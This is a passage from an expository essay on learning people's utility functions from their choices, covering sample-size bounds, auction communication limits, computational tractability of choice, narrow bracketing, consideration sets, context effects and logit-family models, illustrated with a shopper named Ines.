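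Gauthier and colleagues relied on a limit on how sharply demand responds to income. This limit rules out a shopper who switches from all rice to all lentils because she has one more cent, and it makes the dimension finite. The assumption seems safe for food, since no real shopper behaves that way. It is less safe for things people buy whole, such as cars, where a little more money can change the entire purchase.

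### Learning one number per good

Zadimoghaddam and Roth looked for assumptions under which a learner needs only a practical amount of data and computing time. Their simplest case is linear utility, in which each unit of a good adds a fixed value, whatever else is in the basket. Each day, new prices and a new budget are drawn from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know, and the shop has one unit of each good. A buyer with linear utility ranks the goods by value per euro and buys in that order until the money runs out.

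The learner doesn't see the values, but each purchase limits their ratios. If Ines buys more rice than lentils, rice must give her at least as much value per euro. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm uses this as follows:

1. For each pair of goods, store a lower and an upper bound on the ratio of their values. Start with zero and infinity.
2. For each purchase, look at every pair of which the buyer took unequal amounts. The ratio of their prices is a new bound on the ratio of their values. Keep it if it is tighter than the old one.
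3. To predict a purchase at new prices, pick any set of values that respects all the bounds and work out what a buyer with those values would take.

Suppose lentils cost twice as much as rice, and Ines takes rice and no lentils, so lentils are worth at most twice as much to her as rice. On another day the prices are equal and she takes only lentils, so they are worth at least as much to her as rice. If lentils later cost three times as much as rice, the learner can predict that she will buy rice first. If they cost one and a half times as much, the bounds don't determine which she will buy first.

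With n goods there are about n² such bounds. To keep the total chance of an error below δ, the algorithm allows each bound an error probability of about δ/n². The price ratios that would tighten a bound far enough may occur on only that fraction of days, so the learner needs about n²/δ days, multiplied by a logarithmic factor to ensure that every bound is tightened. For 100 goods and δ = 10%, this comes to about 1.2 million purchases, ignoring constant factors, which would take Ines 22,000 years of weekly shopping.

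Zadimoghaddam and Roth left open whether the number of purchases must grow with n². Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) proved in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* that it doesn't. Their method needs on the order of d/ε purchases for d goods, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With their method, the same 100 goods take about 2,300 purchases, or 45 years of weekly shopping.

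Their method looks for one value per good such that the bundle the person bought scores higher than every other bundle they could afford. If many sets of values achieve this, it picks the one that separates the purchased bundles from the others by the widest margin. The proof works because about d of the purchases are enough to reconstruct the learned values. The learner would have reached the same values without the other purchases, so those serve as held-out choices that it predicted correctly.

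Even at this rate of growth, one person can't supply enough data for a whole shop. On the same rough count, learning a linear utility for 33,248 products takes more than 300,000 shopping trips. Linear utility is also about the simplest theory of shopping, and it can't fit some ordinary choices. Suppose pasta, sauce and bread cost €2 each. With €4, Ines buys pasta and sauce. With €2, she buys bread, because neither pasta nor sauce makes a meal alone. The first purchase implies that pasta is worth more to her than bread, and the second implies the opposite, so no linear utility fits both.

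Balcan and colleagues also analysed less rigid theories. In the table, d is the number of goods.

| Form of utility | Purchases needed, in order of magnitude | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each unit of a good adds the same value | d/ε | A fifth kilo of rice being worth less than the first |
| Separable: each good's value rises in up to κ straight segments of known length, each flatter than the last | κd/ε | One good changing the value of another, as sauce does for pasta |
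| Constant elasticity of substitution, with the elasticity known | d/ε | Butter replacing margarine more easily than it replaces bread |
| Leontief: goods are useful only in fixed proportions | A constant number, whatever d is | Buying relatively more of whatever becomes cheaper |

The last row needs so little data because a Leontief buyer takes goods in the same proportions at any prices, so one basket is enough to learn them, though few people shop this way. Zadimoghaddam and Roth also handle smoothly falling values by dividing each good into k steps and bounding the ratios between steps. Using ten steps per good makes the problem about as hard as having twelve times as many goods, so their method needs about 144 times as many purchases.

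A learner that can set the prices does better, as it did with pairs. Balcan and colleagues show that it can find linear values exactly with a number of questions proportional to d times the number of binary digits in each value. For 100 goods and ten digits, this is on the order of 1,000 questions. Zhang and Conitzer, in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, use a form of binary search to learn the values of a buyer who adds up the values of individual goods but wants at most k of them. A seller could run such experiments, but would lose some sales and annoy some customers.

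### More realistic theories cost more

The pasta example suggests choosing a more flexible theory. Basu and Echenique calculated what flexibility costs for choices under uncertainty. In their setting, each option pays an amount that depends on which of several states of the world occurs, such as which of ten candidates wins an election, and nobody knows the true probabilities. They compare three theories:

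- In expected utility, a person assigns a probability to each state and picks the option with the higher average payoff.
- In Choquet expected utility, a person gives a weight to every set of states, and the weight of a set needn't equal the sum of the weights of its members.
- In max–min expected utility, a person considers many possible probability distributions and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst.

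Economists developed the second and third theories because people often avoid bets with unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences, but these more flexible theories can.

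| Theory | Observations needed to rule out an untestable questionnaire, 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 11 | 21 |
| Choquet expected utility | More than 250 | More than 180,000 |
| Max–min expected utility | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Bob needs that many choices to be sure that Alice's questionnaire could have refuted her theory. Accurate prediction takes more, because the formula above divides the dimension by ε. For ten states, 90% accuracy and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 130 choices for expected utility and at least 2,500 for Choquet expected utility.

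The Choquet theory needs a lot of data because ten states form 1,024 sets, and each additional state doubles that number, just as each additional good doubles the number of bundles. The max–min theory has infinite dimension because a set of probability distributions can have any number of corners, but limiting the number of corners makes the dimension finite. Basu and Echenique point out that some theories with a single parameter also have infinite dimension, so counting parameters isn't a reliable way to judge how much data a theory needs. Their figures are low because they assume that the value of each payoff is already known. Learning a person's utility for money at the same time would raise all three dimensions.

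The problem remains when people choose from more than two options at a time. A choice from a large menu shows that the person prefers one option to all the others, but not how the rejected options compare with each other. Basu and Echenique conclude that their results still hold as long as menus stay below some fixed size while the catalogue grows.

### When the parts of a bundle interact

Choosing the questions has helped a great deal so far, but when the items in a bundle affect each other's value, even a learner that can ask anything needs an impossible amount of information. The best evidence comes from combinatorial auctions, in which bidders make offers for combinations of items. Governments have used these auctions to sell radio licences. A licence for one region may be worth more to a company that also has the licence for the neighbouring region.

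*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) examines how much bidders must reveal before anyone can find the most valuable way to divide the items among them. With L items, a full report from one bidder lists a price for each of the 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles, which is more than a billion prices for 30 items. Auction designers had hoped to need far less information by asking only about the bundles that matter.

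Nisan and Segal proved that this can't always work. Their argument uses two bidders, where the second values each bundle at exactly what the first would lose by giving it up, so every division of the items has the same total value. If the first bidder valued one bundle slightly more, the division that gives them that bundle would become the best. A procedure that has to find the best division in every such case must therefore determine the price of every bundle. In the worst case, it must communicate at least as much information as a complete description of one bidder's values.

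Accepting an approximate answer hardly reduces the data needed. With two bidders, selling everything as one bundle to the higher bidder always achieves at least half the best possible value. Nisan and Segal showed that any better guarantee requires the bidders to communicate at least as many bits as there are bundles containing exactly half the items. For 40 items, this is about 138 billion bits, which would take a typist 164 years to enter without a break.

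Unlike predicting what Ines will buy, their problem involves two people and needs values in money, since a ranking wouldn't show whose gain is larger. But the bundles with half the items cause the same trouble for a learner studying one person. None of these bundles contains another, so a person who prefers more to less could rank them in any order. By the loop argument, the VC dimension for rankings of bundles drawn from 40 items is at least about 138 billion.

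### Are these only worst cases?

All these bounds are for the worst case the theory permits, where the person and the source of choices make learning as hard as possible. Real people aren't chosen to make learning hard, and Ines's values for 40 groceries surely have some pattern. A learner that guesses the pattern could succeed with far less data than the bounds require.

In response to this objection, Nisan and Segal prove that the amount of communication still grows exponentially on average for some probability distributions over bidders' values. They don't claim that these distributions are realistic, and they accept that realistic ones might be easier, but they add that no simulation at the time had handled more than about a dozen items. They conclude that anyone who proposes an auction should say which kinds of preferences it works for. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who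 proposes a method for learning utilities, because most of the reduction in data comes from assumptions that we can state and check.

In an auction of L items, L prices are enough instead of 2ᴸ − 1 if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. They are also enough under a weaker condition, that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Both conditions rule out complements, such as neighbouring radio licences or pasta and sauce. Under a still weaker assumption, that each additional item is worth less the more a bidder already has, finding the best division takes exponentially many numbers. But a simple procedure in which each bidder reports one number per item still achieves at least half the best possible value.

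A well-chosen formula for how people weight payments over time can greatly reduce the data needed to learn their preferences. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, Chase and Prasad (2018) study people who choose between plans that pay different amounts in each of T periods. If a person can give each period any weight, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1, or about 360 for monthly payments over 30 years. The standard economic models instead derive all the weights from one or two numbers. In exponential discounting, for example, a delay of t periods multiplies a payment's value by δᵗ, where δ here measures patience and lies between 0 and 1. The dimension then grows only with the logarithm of T, so doubling the number of months barely increases it. However, these models can't represent someone who needs extra money every December, or in the year her daughter starts university.

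For long lists, the usual assumption is that a few features determine the ranking. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) finds that when n options are points in a space with d dimensions, the number of possible rankings falls from n! to the order of n²ᵈ/(2ᵈ·d!). For 10,000 options and five dimensions, this leaves about 10³⁶ rankings out of 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹, and the minimum number of comparisons drops from 118,000 to about 120. But if a person's ranking is among those excluded, the learner can't find it. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) shows this problem in systems that recommend products, where a model with few dimensions can't produce most rankings, whatever data it learns from.

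More data reduces the errors caused by having too few examples, but it can't correct a false assumption. Balcan and colleagues extend their result to buyers who only partly follow the assumed form of utility. If the best function of that form is wrong on a share η of purchases, they guarantee an error of at most η + ε, and a larger sample reduces only ε. Suppose Ines has €4 on two thirds of her trips and €2 on the rest, and always chooses between pasta, sauce and bread as before. The best linear utility correctly predicts when she buys pasta and sauce, but not when she buys bread. A learner restricted to linear utilities will therefore be wrong on at least a third of her trips, even after observing a million of them.

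## Do people have a stable ranking over a large catalogue?

More data helps a learner only if the person has a ranking to learn. Ines could easily have a ranking of five lunches, but she is less likely to have one of every basket she could carry out of a supermarket, especially if she has half an hour to shop.

### Could anyone choose by such a ranking?

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considers a consumer who chooses among hundreds of products in a grocery store, and asks which utility functions she could maximise in a reasonable time. This becomes difficult when goods affect each other's value and their supply is uncertain. Suppose Ines can eat only one fruit before the rest spoils, and she doesn't mind which. She chooses between a voucher for one apple if a coin lands heads and a voucher for one apple if it lands tails. She makes the same choice for pears, based on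 the same coin toss. If she takes heads for one fruit and tails for the other, she always has something to eat. If she takes heads for both, she gets two fruits half the time and nothing the other half. Neither apple voucher is better on its own, so she has to consider the two fruits together.

Two fruits give four combinations of vouchers, but 30 fruits give more than a billion. Suppose a wheel with many equally likely outcomes replaces the coin, and on each outcome exactly two vouchers pay out, for two different fruits. Ines wants the vouchers that leave her hungry on as few outcomes as possible. Choosing them is a problem called MAX 2-SAT, which is to make as many "this or that" statements true as possible. Each outcome of the wheel corresponds to one statement, such as "she took the first apple voucher or the second pear voucher".

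No method can solve every large case of MAX 2-SAT quickly unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

Camara proves that the fruit example is typical, using four assumptions:

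- Ines's choices maximise the average value of some continuous utility function on every menu. The menus include all pairs of lotteries, and all menus where she chooses each component separately, as with the vouchers.
- The time she needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. For n goods, n³ steps would be acceptable but 2ⁿ would not.
- The goods are symmetric, so she doesn't care if the amounts of any two are swapped.
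- P ≠ NP.

Her utility function must then be additively separable, with one term for each good:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i. With such a function, Ines can choose each voucher separately, so 30 fruits require 30 simple comparisons. The proof shows, by contradiction, that a quick method for maximising a symmetric utility function of another form would also solve MAX 2-SAT or a similar, equally hard problem.

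This rules out many utility functions. For example, an investor who cares only about her total income has the utility function f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is additively separable only if f is a straight line. Unless she is indifferent to risk, she will therefore fail to maximise expected utility on some menus.

Symmetry is plausible for an investor, because a euro from one share is as good as a euro from another, but not for a shopper, because rice and saffron are not interchangeable. For shoppers, Camara drops symmetry and derives a looser condition, called Hadwiger separability, from a stronger unproved conjecture. If each good is a dot and a line joins any two goods that affect each other's value, the condition requires the network of lines to stay sparse as the number of goods grows.

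The condition still allows pasta to interact with sauce, and one decision to affect several others. In Camara's example, someone's need for sunscreen and winter coats depends on where she lives, so she can plan her purchases for each possible home and then choose the home. But if Ines's appetite for each food depends on how much she eats of all the others, every dot is connected to every other, and the condition fails.

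This partly helps a learner. If Camara's assumptions hold, people who do maximise expected utility have utility functions of a fairly simple form, which take less data to learn.

Camara's later essay *Tractable Choice* answers the objection that people aren't computers. The theorem assumes only that people can't quickly solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard. If Ines could always pick the best vouchers from a long list, companies could translate their scheduling problems into voucher choices and hire her to solve them.

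The other objection is that the theorem is about worst cases. Suppose a method takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. Ines could stop after a minute and, if she has no answer, choose something reasonable. Camara replies that this is sensible, but that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice on every menu. That reply defends the theorem, but it is less useful to someone learning a utility function from choices. A function that predicted 99% of choices would be excellent, and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

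The theorem also depends on uncertainty. Camara contrasts it with a 2011 result by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman about purchases where the buyer knows what she is getting. If a finite record of such purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that a computer can maximise quickly. The record alone therefore can't show that a shopper's utility function is too complicated for her to maximise.

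### Consistent choices or good ones

Suppose Ines wants just one fruit, so the function she cares about isn't separable. She can't always find the best vouchers quickly, but she can do fairly well by tossing a coin for each fruit. She then goes hungry only if she rejects both vouchers that pay out, which has a probability of one in four. On average she eats on 75% of the outcomes, and no method could exceed 100%.

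However, her choices no longer fit a utility function. Camara proves that this conflict is unavoidable for many goals, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. A way of choosing can have any two of the three properties below, but not all three.

| How Ines chooses | Quick enough | Fits a utility function | Guarantees a fair share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every combination | No | Yes | Yes |
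| Considers each fruit separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tosses coins or uses another approximation | Yes | No | Yes |

With two fruits, Ines can end up with only half of the best result if she considers each separately. Camara shows that on other menus, a quick method that fits a utility function can achieve only a tiny fraction of the best result, even if it allows for some interaction between goods. By contrast, some quick approximations guarantee at least half of the best result on every menu.

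This complicates the idea that consistency is a sign of good decisions, which Choi and colleagues used to interpret their experiment in the Netherlands. Anyone choosing between two accounts can be consistent and also do well, but a perfectly consistent shopper facing hundreds of interacting goods may be following a simple rule that serves her badly. The trilemma concerns guarantees across all menus, though, and Camara doesn't measure how often real shoppers face menus where the conflict matters.

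### Deciding one thing at a time

People may deal with complexity by making each decision on its own. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested this with three groups of about 100 people, recruited from student pools at two Canadian laboratories. Each person made five decisions, some of which had two parts. The experimenters paid out one decision at random, adding together what the person had chosen in both parts if it had two.

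In one experiment, participants used tokens to buy imaginary apples and oranges, and earned

(2/5)·(√apples + √oranges)² dollars.

Participants had a table of payoffs, so they didn't need to calculate square roots. In one decision they had 8 tokens to spend in the first part, where an apple cost 2 tokens and an orange cost 1, and 24 tokens in the second, where each cost 2. Someone who brackets narrowly makes the best choice within each part separately, while someone who brackets broadly makes the choices that give the best total across both parts.

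| Bracketing | First part | Second part | Total | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 apple, 6 oranges | 6 apples, 6 oranges | 7 apples, 12 oranges | $14.93 |
| Broad | 8 oranges | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 10 apples, 10 oranges | $16.00 |

The same tokens would have bought 7 apples and 13 oranges instead of the narrow total of 7 and 12, so no utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can explain the choice. A learner that saw only the totals would find a contradiction in this one decision, even though the person's ranking was stable within each part.

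The other experiments used investments and gifts to strangers. Across all three, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman then looked for the model that best described each person, penalizing models that allowed more patterns of choice. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%.

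Mistaking one kind of bracketing for the other can lead a learner to the wrong preference. In the Ellis and Freeman data, some participants bracketed broadly when dividing money between two strangers. They gave the first stranger $14 and the second $2 in one part of the task, then nothing to the first and $12 to the second in the other part, so each stranger received $14 in total. The first split on its own suggests that these participants cared little about equality.

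These experiments are good evidence that most people bracket narrowly, at least for small stakes, but they don't show that Camara's explanation is right. Combining two parts takes only addition, which is much simpler than the calculations in Camara's theorem, yet most participants didn't do it. In online follow-ups, prompting people to examine both parts made more of them look but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough information to combine the parts but didn't.

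If Ines decides about lunch without thinking about her pension, a learner doesn't need data about her pension to predict her lunches. But she may then have many small rankings and no overall ranking that connects them.

### Products that nobody looked at

A shopper can also have a complete ranking but rarely use most of it. Suppose Ines looks at ten of a shop's 10,000 products and buys one. Her purchase shows that she prefers it to the other nine, but not how she ranks it against the 9,990 she didn't look at. Economists call the ten products her consideration set, but her receipt lists only the one she bought.

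A learner can still infer some of a shopper's preferences if it makes an assumption about attention. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay assume that removing a product she hadn't noticed doesn't change which of the others she notices. Suppose Ines buys brand A when A, B and C are on the shelf. The next week B is sold out, and she buys C. If she noticed every product both weeks, a stable ranking couldn't explain this, because A is still there. Under their assumption, she must have noticed B in the first week, because removing it changed her choice. She bought A anyway, so she prefers A to B. The two purchases don't show how she ranks C.

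This method therefore provides information only when choices appear inconsistent. If removing a rejected product never changes what Ines buys, she might have considered every product or noticed only the one she bought.

Repeated choices allow a more precise method. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) assumes that a person notices each product with its own fixed probability, independently of the others, and picks her favourite of those she notices. Suppose Ines prefers a small brand of tinned tomatoes to a big one, but notices the small brand on only 20% of her trips and the big one on 80%.

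| On the shelf | Buys the small brand | Buys the big brand | Buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brands | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Small brand only | 20% | – | 80% |
| Big brand only | – | 80% | 20% |

A logit model fitted to the first row would imply that she strongly prefers the big brand. It would also predict that she buys the small brand on 56% of trips when the big one is sold out, because it keeps the odds between the small brand and buying nothing at 20 to 16. She actually buys it on 20%. The learner can recover her real preference by comparing the rows. Removing the small brand increases sales of the big one, but removing the big brand doesn't change sales of the small one, so the small brand must be higher in her ranking.

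*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows that a similar asymmetry in how demand responds to prices and other features can separate attention from preference in a wide range of models. The method doesn't require any record of what people looked at.

After Texas opened its electricity market to competition, many households stayed with their old supplier although others charged less. In a model that assumes households consider every supplier, this implies a strong preference for the old one. *Power to Choose?* (Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller, 2017) instead models whether a household considers switching and, if it does, which supplier it picks. The paper finds that households rarely looked for alternatives, and that those that did still favoured the old supplier's brand, so both inattention and preference help explain why households stayed.

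All these methods need the menu or the prices to change often enough, and each relies on an assumption about attention that could be wrong. If the shop moves the small brand to eye level, the chance that shoppers notice it changes, and past sales don't show by how much. Changes in attention could also cause some of the contradictions that researchers have found in supermarket records.

### When the menu changes the ranking

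The menu can affect how people rank options even when they notice every option. Suppose Ines is choosing between a one-litre kettle for €20 and a 1.7-litre kettle for €35. The shop then adds a 1.6-litre kettle for €40, which is worse than the €35 one on both size and price but larger than the €20 one. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that adding an option like this can make people more likely to choose the one that clearly beats it, which is called the attraction effect.

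In a random utility model, each kettle has a utility that may be noisy but doesn't depend on the menu, so adding a kettle can't bring buyers to the others. An increase in their sales is therefore a more serious problem for a learner than near-duplicates, such as a red bus and a blue bus. The logit model handles near-duplicates badly, but more flexible random utility models can handle them.

However, the effect may be uncommon in ordinary shopping. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when they described options with numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that we shouldn't expect it when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that one option is worse. It is therefore a bigger concern for a learner on a website with a table of specifications than in Ines's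 canteen.

Large menus might also stop people from choosing at all. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), a shop offered customers a tasting of either six or 24 jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display. If choice overload is real, it conflicts with random utility in the same way as the attraction effect, because under random utility, adding jams can never make buying nothing more likely.

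Later evidence is mixed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) argued in *Choice Overload* that this average hides real effects in particular conditions. In their meta-analysis, overload depended on the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task, people's uncertainty about their preferences, and their goals. The two analyses are compatible. Large menus are more likely to put people off when they don't yet know what they want, even though there is no general effect. Those people also have the fewest settled preferences for a learner to find.

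People could have a stable ranking and still show context effects. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that two options are easier to compare when their features are similar, or when one is close to being better in every respect. The €40 kettle is easy to compare with the €35 one and hard to compare with the €20 one. Their model explains context effects and preference reversals as systematic mistakes caused by difficult comparisons. If they are right, a learner could recover the ranking by modelling how hard each comparison is.

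In *Rational Inference of Relative Preferences* (2012) and *Learning What to Want* (2015), Srivastava and Schrater propose that a person infers how desirable each option is at the moment of choice, from the available options and her earlier choices, rather than consulting a stored ranking. The inference is rational in the sense that it follows Bayes' rule, but a new option can change how she ranks the old ones. Their model reproduces the main kinds of context effect.

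They also give conditions under which a fixed ordinal utility still describes such a person well. Roughly, the comparisons she has made in different contexts must agree with each other, and she must have made enough of them to put all the options in one order. Ines could meet these conditions at the canteen, where she sees the same five lunches every week. In a supermarket she will never compare more than a tiny fraction of the products with each other, so her ranking of two unfamiliar ones could depend on what is next to them.

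Shubatt and Yang can also explain context effects, so reproducing them doesn't settle which account is right. A more direct test would give two groups different menus to choose from, then offer both the same new menu. If desirability depends on a person's history of choices, the groups should rank the new options differently.

### Options that may have no ranking

A person's ranking might also have gaps. Suppose Ines can spend a year working in Lisbon or a year living near her sister, and she prefers neither. If someone adds €100 to the Lisbon offer, she may still prefer neither, although she would certainly take Lisbon with €100 over Lisbon without it. If she had been indifferent at first, the €100 would have made her prefer Lisbon. Philosophers use this small-improvement argument to show that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another. Joseph Raz called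 the pattern a mark of incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

A learner can easily miss such gaps. If a form offers only "Lisbon" and "near my sister", Ines has to tick one, and her answer looks like any other preference. Even Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire, which lets people say that two options are equally desirable, has no box for "I can't compare them".

Asking about all three pairs could reveal the problem. Suppose she chooses Lisbon over living near her sister half the time, whether or not Lisbon comes with the €100, but always chooses Lisbon with the €100 over Lisbon without it. To fit the even splits, Bradley–Terry would have to give all three options the same utility, so it would wrongly predict an even split between the Lisbon offers.

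Even this pattern doesn't prove that a preference is missing. On Shubatt and Yang's view, the two Lisbon offers are easy to compare because one is simply better, while Lisbon and her sister are hard to compare because they differ in many ways. Ines could have a complete ranking and still choose almost at random in the hard cases. Letting her decline or postpone the choice would provide more evidence, but she might postpone it because it is difficult, even if she would eventually reach a clear preference.

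Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the argument to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't all be measured on a common scale. A reward model will always rank a kind reply against a frank one, even if the people who supplied the comparisons had no settled view. The objection is strongest when the AI system acts on a small difference in score. An arbitrary ranking does little harm when the two replies are equally acceptable.

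### Does the ranking need to be real?

Economists' standard reply to many of these doubts is that people only need to choose as if they were maximising a utility function. Camara also uses this interpretation and points out that many rules of thumb, including bracketing, fit it.

The reply works well when the goal is only to predict choices and the new menus resemble the old ones, as at the canteen. It works less well when no utility function fits the choices, as with the attraction effect or Camara's approximations.

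The reply can also fail when predictions are perfect, if someone uses the function to choose for Ines. Whether it does depends largely on whether the learner accounts for how she brackets. In the shopping experiment, a narrow bracketer's choices within each part agree with the true payoff function. A learner that correctly modeled her as treating the parts separately could learn the function from those choices, then buy her 10 apples and 10 oranges and earn her an extra $1.07.

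The consequences are worse with the fruit vouchers. Suppose the heads vouchers give slightly larger fruit, and Ines takes heads for both because she considers each fruit separately. A utility function with one term for each fruit predicts her choices exactly. An agent that maximised this function for her would also take heads for both, and she would go hungry whenever the coin landed tails.

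## Does describing options by their features solve the problem?

A utility function over labels can't rank a lunch that Ines has never had the chance to choose. The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed a way round this in 1966. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976), a reprint of that proposal, goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions, and people have preferences over the characteristics instead of the goods.

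A kilo of rice and a kilo of lentils each contain roughly 3,500 calories, but the rice has roughly 70 grams of protein and the lentils 240. On this view, when Ines bought 2 kilos of rice and 4 kilos of lentils, she was buying 21,000 calories and 1,100 grams of protein, along with flavour, cooking time and other features. Any other bundle with the same totals would be just as good for her, even if it contained foods she had never bought.

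### What the learner saves

For a shop with 10,000 products, the learner must estimate 9,999 utilities for each customer, since it can fix one at zero. A full table of how each product's price affects demand for every product has 100 million entries. If 20 features describe the products well enough, the learner needs only 20 weights for each customer. One of these is the weight on price, which replaces the whole table when combined with a formula for choice probabilities. The learner also needs less data. By the rough formula from learning theory, it can predict 90% of error-free choices between pairs after about 230 observed choices instead of 100,000.

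A learner that uses features can also place the dumplings. Suppose Ines cares about two features, spiciness and portion size. Based on her earlier choices, the values of exp(u) for curry, pasta and soup are in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3.

| Lunch | Spiciness | Portion | Proportional to exp(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 2 | 400 g | 28 |
| Pasta | 0 | 400 g | 7 |
| Soup | 1 | 300 g | 3 |
| Dumplings | 1 | 400 g | 14 (predicted) |

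Curry and pasta differ only by two points of spiciness, and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of curry, so each point doubles the odds. Pasta is one point milder than soup but 100 grams larger, and the odds of 7 to 3 in its favour imply that the extra 100 grams multiply the odds by 14/3. Dumplings are as spicy as soup and 100 grams larger, so their value is soup's 3 multiplied by 14/3, which is 14. The learner can therefore predict, before Ines has seen any dumplings, that she will choose curry over them two times out of three.

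Two weights can always fit two gaps exactly, so the three old lunches don't test this theory. The first test is whether she takes the dumplings as often as predicted.

### The conditional logit model

The calculation above is a small case of the conditional logit model, the kind of model McFadden used to forecast how many people would ride BART. It is the logit model with a weighted sum of features in place of a separate utility for each option, and it has four steps:

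1. Describe each option i by a list of features xᵢ, such as price and portion size.
2. Give each feature a weight β. The predictable part of an option's utility is the weighted sum Vᵢ = β·xᵢ.
3. Put these sums into the logit formula, so that the probability of choosing option i is exp(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Vⱼ) over every option j on the menu.
4. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.

At the best weights, the total spiciness of the lunches Ines took equals the expected total under the model, and the same holds for every other feature.

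Step 3 has a consequence that causes most of the trouble with this model. If we divide the probability of option A by that of option B, the sum over the menu cancels:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(V_A) / exp(V_B) = exp(V_A − V_B)

No other option appears on the right side, so the odds between A and B are the same on every menu that contains both. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Rodríguez explains, Luce started by requiring that these odds never depend on the menu and derived the formula from that. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on which options are on the menu.

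### The red bus and the blue bus

Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the standard counterexample. Commuters can drive or take a bus, both take equally long, and travel time is the only feature in the model. Suppose all the buses are red and half the commuters drive. The operator then paints half of the buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. But the model now has three options with equal utility, so it predicts a third for each, which means a third of the drivers would switch to the bus because of the paint. With ten colours of bus, the model would predict that only 9% of commuters drive.

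The flaw also distorts forecasts for products that are similar but not identical. Brownstone and Train (1999) discuss a small electric car in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*. Among households that look alike in the data, logit predicts that the electric car takes the same proportion of buyers from large luxury cars as from small petrol cars. If it wins 10% of the market, logit predicts that each existing type of car loses 10% of its sales. But if all its buyers would otherwise have bought subcompacts, which had 20% of the market, subcompact sales would halve and sales of other types wouldn't change.

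Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) shows this with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Suppose people choose evenly between any two of the three, but when offered all three, half take the pony and a quarter take each bicycle. A model that uses only average utilities must give all three the same utility to fit the choices between pairs, but must give the pony a higher utility to fit the choices among all three, so it can't fit both. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise therefore fails too, as does any other formula that ignores how similar the options are.

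### Two repairs and what they cost

Nested logit puts similar options into groups, called nests. The noise has a part that all options in a nest share, so a commuter who feels like taking a bus today feels that way about both colours. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options in a nest are. The nest as a whole competes with a weight of

(Σ exp(Vᵢ/λ))^λ,

where the sum covers the options in the nest. With λ = 1 this is ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, the nest counts as no more than its best option.

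| λ for the bus nest | Drive | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The formula is still quick to calculate, but someone has to choose the nests. A frozen vegetarian lasagne could go with frozen food, pasta or vegetarian meals, and there are 115,975 ways to divide ten products into groups. Brownstone and Train also point out that the original flaw remains within each nest. If the bus nest includes a luxury coach, the coach and the first blue bus would lose the same percentage of their passengers to a second blue bus.

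Mixed logit lets the weights vary from person to person. Suppose half the commuters like buses and half dislike them, so being a bus adds 3 to an option's utility for the first half and subtracts 3 for the second. With red buses only, 50% drive, as before. When blue buses appear, about 2% of the bus lovers and 91% of the others drive, so the overall share is 47%, close to the correct 50%. Choices within each half still follow ordinary logit and keep its faults, but the overall shares no longer follow it.

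In general, the probability of choosing option i is the logit formula averaged over a distribution of weights:

Pᵢ = ∫ Lᵢ(β) f(β) dβ,

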